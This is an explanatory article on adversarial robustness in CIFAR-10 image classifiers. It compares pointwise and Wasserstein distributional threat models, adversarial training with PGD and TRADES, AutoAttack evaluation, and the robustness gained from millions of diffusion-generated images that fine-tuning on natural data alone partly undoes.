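# Loss of pointwise adversarial robustness when models pre-trained on huge synthetic datasets are fine-tuned on a small natural dataset

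## What are pointwise and distributional robustness?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier can label a photograph of a cat correctly, then label it "dog" after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They measure robustness by attacking a set of test images and counting how many the network still classifies correctly.

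Pointwise robustness is a model's accuracy under the usual rule for attacks, which lets the attacker change every image by up to a fixed amount. Distributional robustness is its accuracy under a newer rule that limits the average change across the whole dataset, so the attacker can change some images a lot and others only a little.

Pointwise and distributional robustness can move in opposite directions. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) briefly fine-tuned five classifiers that already resisted small changes to their inputs well. Three of the five had originally learned from far more images than the standard dataset holds. In those three, at the training settings that worked best, pointwise robustness fell by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points while distributional robustness rose. Explaining how this can happen requires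 exact definitions of both measures and some idea of how people compute them.

### Small changes to small pictures

The experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The l∞ distance between two pictures is the largest difference between corresponding numbers. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker raise or lower all 3,072 numbers at once, each by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took this budget from earlier research, which had chosen it so that the true label should stay the same for every picture within that distance of the original.

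A rule of this kind is called a threat model. In the work discussed here, the attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. Nobody can compute that share exactly for a large network, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists.

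RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues describe, is a public leaderboard with a library of downloadable robust models. It excludes designs that make attacks fail without making the network more robust, such as classifiers that behave randomly or whose output gives an attacker no gradient to follow. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for l∞ changes of 8/255, the newest from 2024. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28% and scores 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Even the leading model therefore misclassifies about a quarter of the tiny test photographs when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

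### Training against an attacker

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on images altered so as to raise the network's loss (the number that measures how wrong its outputs are). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

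Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights of the network, δ the change and ε the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging change to the image, and the developer solves the outer minimization by finding weights for which even that change does little harm.

To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point near the image and repeats one step:

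$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then clips any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps of size 2, with ε set to 8, and tested with twenty steps. Their wide network correctly classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images.

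Some of that drop in clean accuracy seems to come with the method, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a loss that lets the developer set the exchange rate. They split the errors under attack into two parts. The network gets some images wrong even when nobody touches them. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, that a permitted change carries them across. Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each part:

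$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image, f(x), and the attacked image, f(x′). In practice, this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another (*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2020). The penalty does not use the correct label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

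The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6, their network's accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92% on clean images and rose from 49.14% to 56.61% under twenty-step PGD. The β = 6 network is one of the five that Bai and colleagues later trained further, and they kept the weight of 6 in their own loss.

That further training is called fine-tuning. Pre-training is a model's first and longest round of training, often on a large dataset, which for the leading robust classifiers includes millions of generated images. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights for a short time, usually on a smaller or more specific dataset. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 20 passes over part of the original CIFAR-10 training set.

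### Why one attack is not enough

Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure from any valid attack is the best estimate. A single run of PGD often overestimates robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this partly to PGD's fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which each team chooses for itself. Adding more steps does not fix a badly chosen step size, because the loss levels off after a few steps.

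Another cause is the cross-entropy loss, which PGD is normally used to increase. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A developer can cause this accidentally by training a network with large raw outputs, even though multiplying all the outputs by a positive constant doesn't change the network's decisions.

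Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method run on a different loss, a ratio of differences between outputs, which rescaling cannot flatten;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradient at all.

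An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Relying on a single attack can be very misleading, since one CIFAR-10 model in their tests kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% against the attack on the ratio loss. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was more than ten percentage points lower. The TRADES network's accuracy dropped comparatively little, from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%.

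AutoAttack can also overestimate a model's robustness, so RobustBench's maintainers invite attacks tailored to particular models and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

Bai and colleagues (2025) measured pointwise robustness with twenty-step PGD. They obtained 57.05% for the TRADES network, about four points above the AutoAttack result at nearly the same budget. This gap exceeds the 1.4 to 3.1 points that the three models lost at their best fine-tuning settings, though losses were far larger at some other settings. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning under the same attack removes much of the overestimate, but only if PGD overestimates by a similar margin both times.

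### From single images to the whole dataset

The pointwise threat model treats each image separately. The distributional threat model treats the 10,000 test images as a distribution P in which each image has probability 1/10,000. The attacker replaces P with another distribution Q, and the threat model limits how far Q may be from P.

The limit uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures the effort of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability around. A transport plan states how much probability goes from each original image to each altered one. Take the distance that each bit of probability travels, raise it to the power p, average over all the probability, and take the p-th root. The Wasserstein-p distance is the value for the cheapest plan:

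$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here π ranges over all transport plans from P to Q, and z is an image with its label. The distance d is the l∞ distance between two images if their labels match and infinite otherwise, so the attacker can change images but not labels.

One reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance is that it accounts for how near the attacked pictures lie to the originals. Measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence ignore this, which matters because an attacked dataset may have no picture exactly in common with the original. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) also reports close mathematical links between limits on the Wasserstein distance and ordinary adversarial training, but no strong link for the family of divergences that includes Kullback–Leibler.

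Suppose now that an attacker changes image i by a distance δᵢ, for N images in all, with budget ε. To stay within the limit it is enough that

$$\max_i \delta_i \le \varepsilon \quad (p=\infty), \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon \quad (p=2).$$

As p grows, the largest single change increasingly dominates the average, and at p = ∞ it alone determines the result. No image may then move further than ε, which is the pointwise threat model. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that the training problem at p = ∞ coincides with the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. The ∞ in W∞ refers to the images within a dataset, unlike the ∞ in l∞, which refers to the pixels within one image. Both threat models discussed here use l∞ inside the image and differ only in p.

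With p = 2, the budget limits only the root-mean-square change. If every image moves by at most ε, the root-mean-square change is also at most ε, so a W2 attacker can use every permitted pointwise attack, as well as others. At equal budget, true W2 accuracy therefore cannot exceed true pointwise accuracy.

Measured accuracy can be higher under a W2 attack than under a pointwise one if the W2 attack is poor. Bai and colleagues (2023) averaged results over leading RobustBench models at 8/255 and found 57.66% accuracy under pointwise AutoAttack, 61.32% under a W2 version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and 79.00% under a W2 version on Croce and Hein's ratio loss. A competent W2 attack would lower accuracy at least as much as a pointwise one, so both W2 attacks were clearly wasting budget. When the researchers set the ratio loss to zero for images the network already misclassified, so that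 the attack used no more of its budget on them, accuracy fell to 45.46%. In 2023, the W2 threat model had no established benchmark attack comparable to AutoAttack, so W2 figures deserve more caution.

### Four images

A toy example shows where the W2 attacker's extra strength comes from. Distances are in units of 1/255, and the budget is 8. Four correctly classified test images lie 2, 4, 10 and 14 units from the decision boundary, so changes of those sizes are just enough to alter their predicted labels. The W2 attacker can make the average squared change as large as 8² = 64, so the squared changes across the four images can total up to 4 × 64 = 256.

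| Distance to the boundary | Pointwise attacker, at most 8 per image | W2 attacker, 256 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | succeeds | succeeds, cost 4 |
| 4 | succeeds | succeeds, cost 16 |
| 10 | fails | succeeds, cost 100 |
| 14 | fails | fails: cost 196, only 136 left |

The pointwise attacker fools two images, which leaves 50% accuracy. It may change the first image by 8 but needs to change it by only 2, and it cannot use the remainder on another image. The W2 attacker can shift unused change between images, so it fools three, with squared changes that total 4 + 16 + 100 = 120, and leaves 25% accuracy.

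Strictly, the definition also allows a transport plan to move part of an image's probability and leave the rest in place. The attacker can therefore use the remaining 136 to move 136/196, or about 69%, of the fourth image's share, which lowers accuracy to about 8%. On a test set of 10,000 images, such fractions make almost no difference.

The same arithmetic shows how pointwise accuracy can fall while W2 accuracy rises. Suppose the four distances are 2, 9, 9 and 9. The pointwise attacker fools only the first image, which leaves 75% accuracy. The W2 attacker fools all four, because their squared distances sum to 4 + 3 × 81 = 247, which is within its budget, so accuracy is 0%. Now suppose that further training changes the distances to 2, 7, 20 and 20. Pointwise accuracy drops to 50%, because a second image is now within the limit of 8. W2 accuracy rises to 50%, because the two far images now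 have squared distances of 400 each, which is too much for the budget. Pointwise accuracy depends only on how many images lie beyond the limit, while W2 accuracy also depends on how far beyond it they lie, because fooling a more distant image uses more of the attacker's budget.

### What each measure stands for

Pointwise robustness is the measure for someone who needs assurance about every input. Mądry and colleagues argued that bringing the worst-case loss close to zero in training guarantees "that no allowed attack will fool the network". Current classifiers are far from that guarantee on CIFAR-10, and surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a proof. Still, the measure concerns whether anyone can make the network fail on a particular picture. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker outside the laboratory may also rotate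 a picture or shift its colours.

*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) distinguishes pointwise robustness, which is whether the prediction for a given data point stays constant, from distributional robustness, which is how average performance changes when the data differ from the training data. Distributional robustness suits someone who expects incoming images to drift and can accept some errors as long as the total stays low. It is still a worst-case measure, because it gives accuracy under the most harmful shift of a given average size. Ordinary blur or camera noise would usually do less damage than a shift of the same size chosen to cause errors.

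An average limit also gives up the protection that the figure of 8/255 was meant to provide for each picture. Over 10,000 test images, the W2 limit allows a total change of 640,000 squared units, and turning any picture into uniform grey takes at most about 16,300. The attacker could therefore erase 39 pictures completely, and no classifier could be expected to identify them. Those pictures are only 0.4% of the test set, so erasing them hardly affects accuracy, but a good W2 score does not guarantee anything about any particular image.

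Bai and colleagues (2023) give another reason to care about distributional robustness. Training images are only a sample of the images a classifier might be given. If the true distribution lies within a small Wasserstein distance of that sample, a model that performs well on every distribution within that distance will also perform well on the true one. The argument is sound, but the basic bound behind it is weak for images. The expected distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks at a rate of N^(−1/n), where N is the number of images and n is the number of values in each. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values, that factor is 0.996, compared with 1 for a single image. They cite later work with bounds that do not depend on n, under stricter assumptions.

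## How do millions of generated images raise pointwise robustness?

Fifty thousand photographs are plenty for ordinary classification, since the classifier that Bunzel lists reached 99.5% accuracy without extra data. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues report in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that adversarial training on the same photographs had reached a robust accuracy of only 57.14% at 8/255 by 2020. Larger training sets have since raised that figure to almost 74%, and nearly all the added images are synthetic.

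### Why attacks make the data run short

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, explained the shortage with a model simple enough to work through by hand. A picture has d values and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. In the typical picture of each class, every value equals y. Each actual picture adds Gaussian noise to every value, with a standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4) that grows with the size of the picture, where c is a constant such as ½. Any single value then gives almost no information about the class, but all d values together identify it.

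A learner can multiply each of n training pictures by its label and average the results. The average is a template w, equal to the true pattern of ones plus an error of about σ/√n in each value. The learner assigns a new picture x to class +1 if the dot product w·x is positive.

One training image is enough for ordinary accuracy. The signal in w·x is about d, and with n = 1 the noise is about σ²√d = c²d. With c = ½, the signal is four times the noise at any image size, so mistakes are rare.

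An attacker who can change every value by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. When the errors in the template are large, that sum is about 0.8·d·σ/√n. The signal survives only if

$$n \gtrsim 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 = 0.64\,c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The template's errors mostly cancel on an ordinary picture, because the picture's noise is unrelated to them. But the attacker pushes every value in whichever direction the template is wrong, so the errors add up. For a picture with 3,072 values and c = ½, a change of about one third per value removes all of the signal for a template built from one picture, but only a third of it for the perfect template.

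Robust learning in this model therefore needs a number of pictures that grows with √d, while ordinary learning needs one. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can manage with fewer, up to a logarithmic factor. Photographs don't follow a simple Gaussian distribution, so the formula can't be used to predict how many images CIFAR-10 needs. It does show how a dataset can be large enough for ordinary learning but far too small for robust learning.

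### Photographs without labels

The extra pictures don't have to come with labels. In the Gaussian model, a template made from a single labelled picture classifies clean pictures well enough to label thousands of new ones, and averaging those gives a much better template. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and applied it to CIFAR-10. They took 500,000 pictures from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and trained a robust network on the enlarged set. That network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 59.53%, according to RobustBench.

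*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the same 500,000 pictures with an improved training procedure. The robust accuracy of a network with 36 million weights rose from 54.44% to 63.05%. But real pictures of the right kind are not always available, and the creators of the Tiny Images collection have since withdrawn it because it contains offensive images. These problems gave researchers a reason to try synthetic pictures.

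### The recipe

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used the version of the recipe that most later work follows.

1. Train a generative model on the 50,000 original training photographs and nothing else. Theirs was a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. To produce a new picture, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in about 20 steps.
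2. Draw samples. They generated 5 million pictures, 500,000 for each of the ten classes.
3. Label them. Their generator takes the desired class as an input, so that class serves as the label. Rebuffi and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues had used generators without this input, and an ordinary classifier chose the labels.
4. Filter them. An ordinary classifier scored each picture, and Wang and colleagues kept the top-scoring 20% of each class, which left 1 million. When they wanted more than 1 million they skipped this step.
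5. Train a new classifier adversarially, with a fixed share of originals in every batch. They used the TRADES loss and ten-step PGD.

The original-to-generated ratio is the share of original images in each batch. At a ratio of 0.3, each batch contains three originals for every seven generated images. Wang and colleagues still counted 50,000 images as one epoch, so an epoch at this ratio contains 15,000 originals and 35,000 generated images and takes no longer than before.

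The network still trains on each original picture far more often than on each generated one. In a run of 400 epochs with 1 million generated pictures, it trains on each original about 120 times and on each generated picture about 14 times. For the largest run, with 50 million generated pictures, a ratio of 0.2 and 2,000 epochs, the same arithmetic gives about 400 times per original and fewer than two per generated picture.

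### What can a generator add?

It may seem odd that this works, because the generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs available to the classifier and so has no further information about what cats and lorries look like. The recipe would fail in the Gaussian model. A generator fitted to a handful of pictures would centre its clouds on the average of those pictures, so averaging a million of its samples would give the same flawed template. Unlabelled photographs avoid this problem because they come from the true clouds.

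With real images, then, the generator must be extracting something from the originals that adversarial training does not. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They froze a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and added a loss term that rewards the classifier for having internal activations similar to the diffusion model's. Without any generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%.

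In a control experiment, the same encoder architecture was trained to classify noisy images instead of generating clean ones, and its activations were used as the target. With 1 million generated images in training, robust accuracy was 62.62% with this target, 63.35% with no target and 64.09% with the diffusion model's activations. So the benefit depends on learning to generate images, and exposure to noise does not explain it.

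Generated images also fill gaps between the original photographs. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of several generators and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training photographs, the test photographs and the other generated images, measuring distance in the feature space of Inception, a standard image network. A useful generator should produce images about as close to unseen photographs as to the ones it trained on. *Mixup*, an older technique that blends pairs of training photographs, does not do this, since 90.34% of its images are closest to a training photograph and only 3.91% to a test photograph.

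| Source of 1 million extra pictures | Nearest to a training photo | Nearest to a test photo | Nearest to another generated picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 60.73% |

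The same network reaches 54.44% robust accuracy when trained on the original images alone, so every generator helped, even the Gaussian one, whose samples are little more than coloured blurs. Gowal and colleagues warn that the distance measure is crude, but the rows fall in the same order by distance as by robust accuracy.

To explain why even blurs can help, they worked out conditions under which training on generated pictures would be as good as training on real ones:

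- the classifier that supplies the labels is right about every realistic picture;
- the generator has some chance of producing something close to any realistic picture;
- it never produces pictures that lie within the attack budget of a realistic one and fool the labelling classifier.

These conditions are enough for a network of unlimited capacity, even if the generated distribution doesn't resemble the real one in any other way. A network of limited capacity also needs the generated distribution to match the real one, because fitting unrealistic images leaves less capacity for realistic ones. The bound behind this claim uses the Wasserstein distance, this time between the generated and real distributions.

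No actual classifier or generator fully meets these conditions, but the method still works when they are far from met. When Gowal and colleagues labelled the DDPM pictures with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, the robust network still reached 58.15%. Capacity also mattered, as the theory suggests. When 99% of the training pictures were Gaussian blurs and 1% were realistic pictures from all ten classes, the largest network beat the smallest by 17.37 percentage points.

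It is less clear how much realism matters. Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Going from five steps to twenty lowered the FID from 35.54 to 1.82 and raised robust accuracy from 57.78% to 63.35%. Most of that gain came from eliminating very bad pictures, since ten steps, with an FID of 2.48, already gave 62.81%. StyleGAN2's pictures were less useful than DDPM's despite their better FID (2.57 against 3.15), so FID is an imperfect guide.

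Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the essential factor. They found that a network trained with generated images needs 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained without them. They suggest this may be because generated images are easier to classify than photographs.

### From 57% to 74%

Rebuffi and colleagues showed in March 2021 that diffusion samples could provide most of the robustness gain that extra real images provide. One million DDPM samples raised their smaller network's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 60.73%, a gain of 6.29 points. BigGAN samples added 1.55 points and VDVAE samples 1.07. The 500,000 real images from Tiny Images added about two points more than the DDPM samples. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also reported experiments with diffusion samples, using equal numbers of real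 and synthetic images in each batch.

Gowal and colleagues closed the gap between generated and real images by using 100 million generated samples and training for 2,000 epochs. Wang and colleagues then kept almost the same training procedure but replaced DDPM with a better diffusion model. With only 1 million generated images, their small network reached 63.35% robust accuracy, nearly matching the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues got from a network of that size with 100 million.

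| Work | Generated pictures | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without extra data, 2020 | none | WideResNet, 70 layers | 57.14% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million | WideResNet, 70 layers | 63.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | WideResNet, 70 layers | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | WideResNet, 70 layers | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | WideResNet, 94 layers | 73.71% |
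| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 50 million | vision transformer | 72.03% |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% for the 2020 network to 93.25% for Wang and colleagues' best network. Raising β in TRADES increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, whereas extra data improved both.

More pictures help only if the network is large enough and trains for long enough to use them. Wang and colleagues trained their smaller network for 400 epochs with different amounts of generated data:

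| Generated pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 63.35% |
| 5 million | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% |

Increasing the number of generated images from 500,000 to 50 million added less than two percentage points of robust accuracy. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the same network's robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered its best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. Long training on a small set also causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images.

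Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of data. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, so scaling alone would not close the gap to clean accuracy. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026.

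The second entry has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%, which Bunzel gives as the record. It is the same network with a small addition from *MeanSparse* (2024), applied after training, that suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. RobustBench also records an attack adapted to this addition, which replaces the addition's gradient with an approximation and lowers the score to 73.10%. This is below the unmodified network's 73.71%, which is therefore the better figure for the state of the art.

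In 2026, Huang and colleagues raised a vision transformer's robustness from 71.31% to 72.03% by adding diffusion activations, using a sixth as many generated images as the leading model. Their method gained 2.44 points without generated images, but only 0.74 with 1 million and 0.55 with 20 million. The architectures differ slightly, but the pattern suggests that the activations and the images provide some of the same information.

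### How many originals belong in a batch?

The experiments most relevant to fine-tuning varied the proportion of original images in the training data. Rebuffi and colleagues trained their smaller network from scratch many times, with proportions from 0 (generated images only) to 1 (originals only). Every generator improved on originals alone at its best proportion, but that proportion differed between generators. For the Gaussian blurs in Gowal and colleagues' version of the experiment, the best proportion was 0.8, which raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Any proportion from 0.5 to 0.9 helped, and below 0.5 robust accuracy dropped.

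With good diffusion samples the optimum moves a long way towards generated pictures. Wang and colleagues found that 0.3 gave both the highest clean and the highest robust accuracy with 1 million pictures. With 5 million they compared only 0.2 and 0.3:

| Batch size and epochs | Ratio 0.2 | Ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 512, 400 epochs | 64.25% | 64.05% |
| 1,024, 800 epochs | 65.53% | 65.40% |
| 2,048, 1,600 epochs | 66.34% | 66.29% |

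They chose 0.2 for all their larger sets, but the differences are tiny. When they trained one configuration five times, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so single runs can't establish that 0.2 is better than 0.3. A firmer finding is that one million generated images alone gave higher robust accuracy than the 50,000 originals alone. Rebuffi and colleagues found this with DDPM, and Wang and colleagues found it with the newer diffusion model.

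In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) also found that a ratio of 0.3 worked best. They trained networks whose robustness can be proved mathematically, a different method from adversarial training, and they did not filter the generated images. Their preliminary test used the same generated data as Wang and colleagues, so it is only partly independent.

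Some theory supports an optimum between using only real data and using only synthetic data. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) treats synthetic data as a regulariser, which keeps a model from depending too much on individual training examples. More synthetic data makes the model more stable but also biases it towards the generator's mistakes. The paper's bound on test error is U-shaped in the synthetic share, and the best share rises as the Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic data falls. If the two distributions were identical, it would be best to use only synthetic data. The analysis covers ordinary error, so applying it to robust accuracy is an analogy, but it fits the difference between blurs and diffusion samples well.

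For a network trained on such a mixture, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 alone sets the ratio to 1 but adds no new photographs. Wang and colleagues' largest network has already trained on each original about 400 times, and fine-tuning it for 20 passes, the most Bai and colleagues used, would bring the total to about 420. The main change in the data is the removal of the generated images, which moves training to the weaker end of the curve. A network by Wang and colleagues was among those that lost pointwise robustness in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

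This makes a loss of robustness plausible but does not predict its size. Each point on the curve comes from a network trained from random weights at a constant ratio. At 400 epochs, networks trained at ratios of 0.3 and 1 differ by about nine points, while the fine-tuned networks lost 1.4 to 3.1 points at their best settings. In a short run at a ratio of 1, a network might lose some of those nine points, or almost none if the learning rate is low enough. Bai and colleagues also changed the loss function, so the ratio is not the only possible cause of the drop in robustness.

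### Near-copies of the test images

All these gains are measured on the same 10,000 test photographs. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this inflates the gains. They found that large synthetic sets contain pictures much closer to the test photographs, in feature space, than any in the original training set. The test photographs with the closest synthetic matches benefited most from synthetic training data. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic pictures, such as the 1% most similar to the test photographs, gave robustness comparable to training on the full set. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage" and say that the networks in effect train on near-duplicates of the test photographs.

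If they are right, some of the rise from 57% to 74% reflects how densely the synthetic pictures surround these particular test photographs. That would not mean the test set leaked, because the generator trained only on the training photographs and can produce a near-copy of a test photograph only by having learned what such photographs look like. A set of 50 million pictures will also contain closer matches than a set of 50,000 because it is a thousand times larger. When Gowal and colleagues compared equal numbers of pictures, the DDPM pictures were not disproportionately close to the test set.

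Near-copies should be just as dense around a new photograph of the same kind. If so, the extra data helps through these near-copies, and the gain in robustness is real for pictures that resemble CIFAR-10, though it may be much smaller for pictures that don't.

The 1% result is also less striking than it sounds, because in Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, 500,000 pictures (1% of 50 million) chosen without reference to the test set already gave 62.76%, compared with 64.53% for all 50 million. The informative comparison is between the most similar 1% and a random 1%. Choosing pictures by their similarity to the test set also uses information that no developer should have, so a good score from that selection doesn't show that the full set's score comes from the same pictures.

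Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Pan and colleagues. Testing the networks on new photographs, collected in the same way as CIFAR-10 but not used in any of the selection, would distinguish between the two readings. If the networks trained on generated images kept their lead on these photographs, the objection would be much weaker.

If part of a network's robust accuracy depends on synthetic images close to the test photographs, fine-tuning without those images could reduce an advantage specific to the benchmark. Some of the measured loss of robustness would then not carry over to new images.

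## What happened when five robust models were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 alone?

Bai and colleagues (2025) set out to raise distributional robustness, and the loss of pointwise robustness in three of their five networks was a side effect. Their 2023 measurements suggest there was room for improvement. A network by Rebuffi and colleagues, trained with extra real photographs, kept 66.58% accuracy under pointwise AutoAttack and 47.97% under a distributional (W2) attack at the same budget. A network by Gowal and colleagues, trained with 100 million generated images, kept 66.11% and 59.34%. Since two networks with nearly equal pointwise accuracy can differ by eleven points in W2 accuracy, a short round of extra training might raise W2 accuracy with little or no loss of pointwise accuracy.

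To train against a W2 attacker, a developer has to find, for each batch of images, a very harmful distribution within the attacker's budget. The method is based on a formula that shows where a small budget does the most damage.

### Where a small budget does the most damage

Write J(x, y) for the loss on an image x with label y, and V(δ) for the highest average loss that an attacker with budget δ can cause. V(0) is then the average loss on the unaltered images. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, derived the general result that Bai and colleagues use:

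$$V(\delta) = V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon + o(\delta), \qquad \Upsilon = \Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|_1^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1$$

The error term o(δ) becomes negligible compared with δ as the budget shrinks. The steepness ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all 3,072 entries in an image's gradient. It measures how fast the loss rises when the attacker moves every pixel value in its most harmful direction. The sensitivity Υ is the mean steepness over the dataset for the pointwise attacker (p = ∞, q = 1) and the root mean square steepness for the W2 attacker (p = 2, q = 2).

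The W2 case takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose image i has steepness gᵢ and the attacker moves it by mᵢ. For small moves its loss rises by about mᵢgᵢ. The attacker wants the average of mᵢgᵢ to be as large as possible while the root mean square of the mᵢ stays at δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice makes each move proportional to the steepness:

$$m_i = \delta\,\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon}$$

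Substituting this back gives an average rise of exactly δΥ.

Take four images with steepness 1, 1, 3 and 5, and a budget of 8. The squares average 9, so Υ = 3.

| Steepness | Pointwise attacker's move | W2 attacker's move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 13.3 |

The pointwise attacker raises the average loss by 8 × 2.5 = 20. The W2 attacker raises it by 8 × 3 = 24, because it moves budget from the two images where the loss barely changes to the one where the loss is steepest.

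The formula treats the loss as a straight line, which is a poor approximation for large changes. Bai and colleagues found in 2023 that a budget of 8/255 is too large for this approximation to be accurate for most of the networks they examined. One big step in the direction the formula gives would therefore be a weak attack, so they take many small steps instead.

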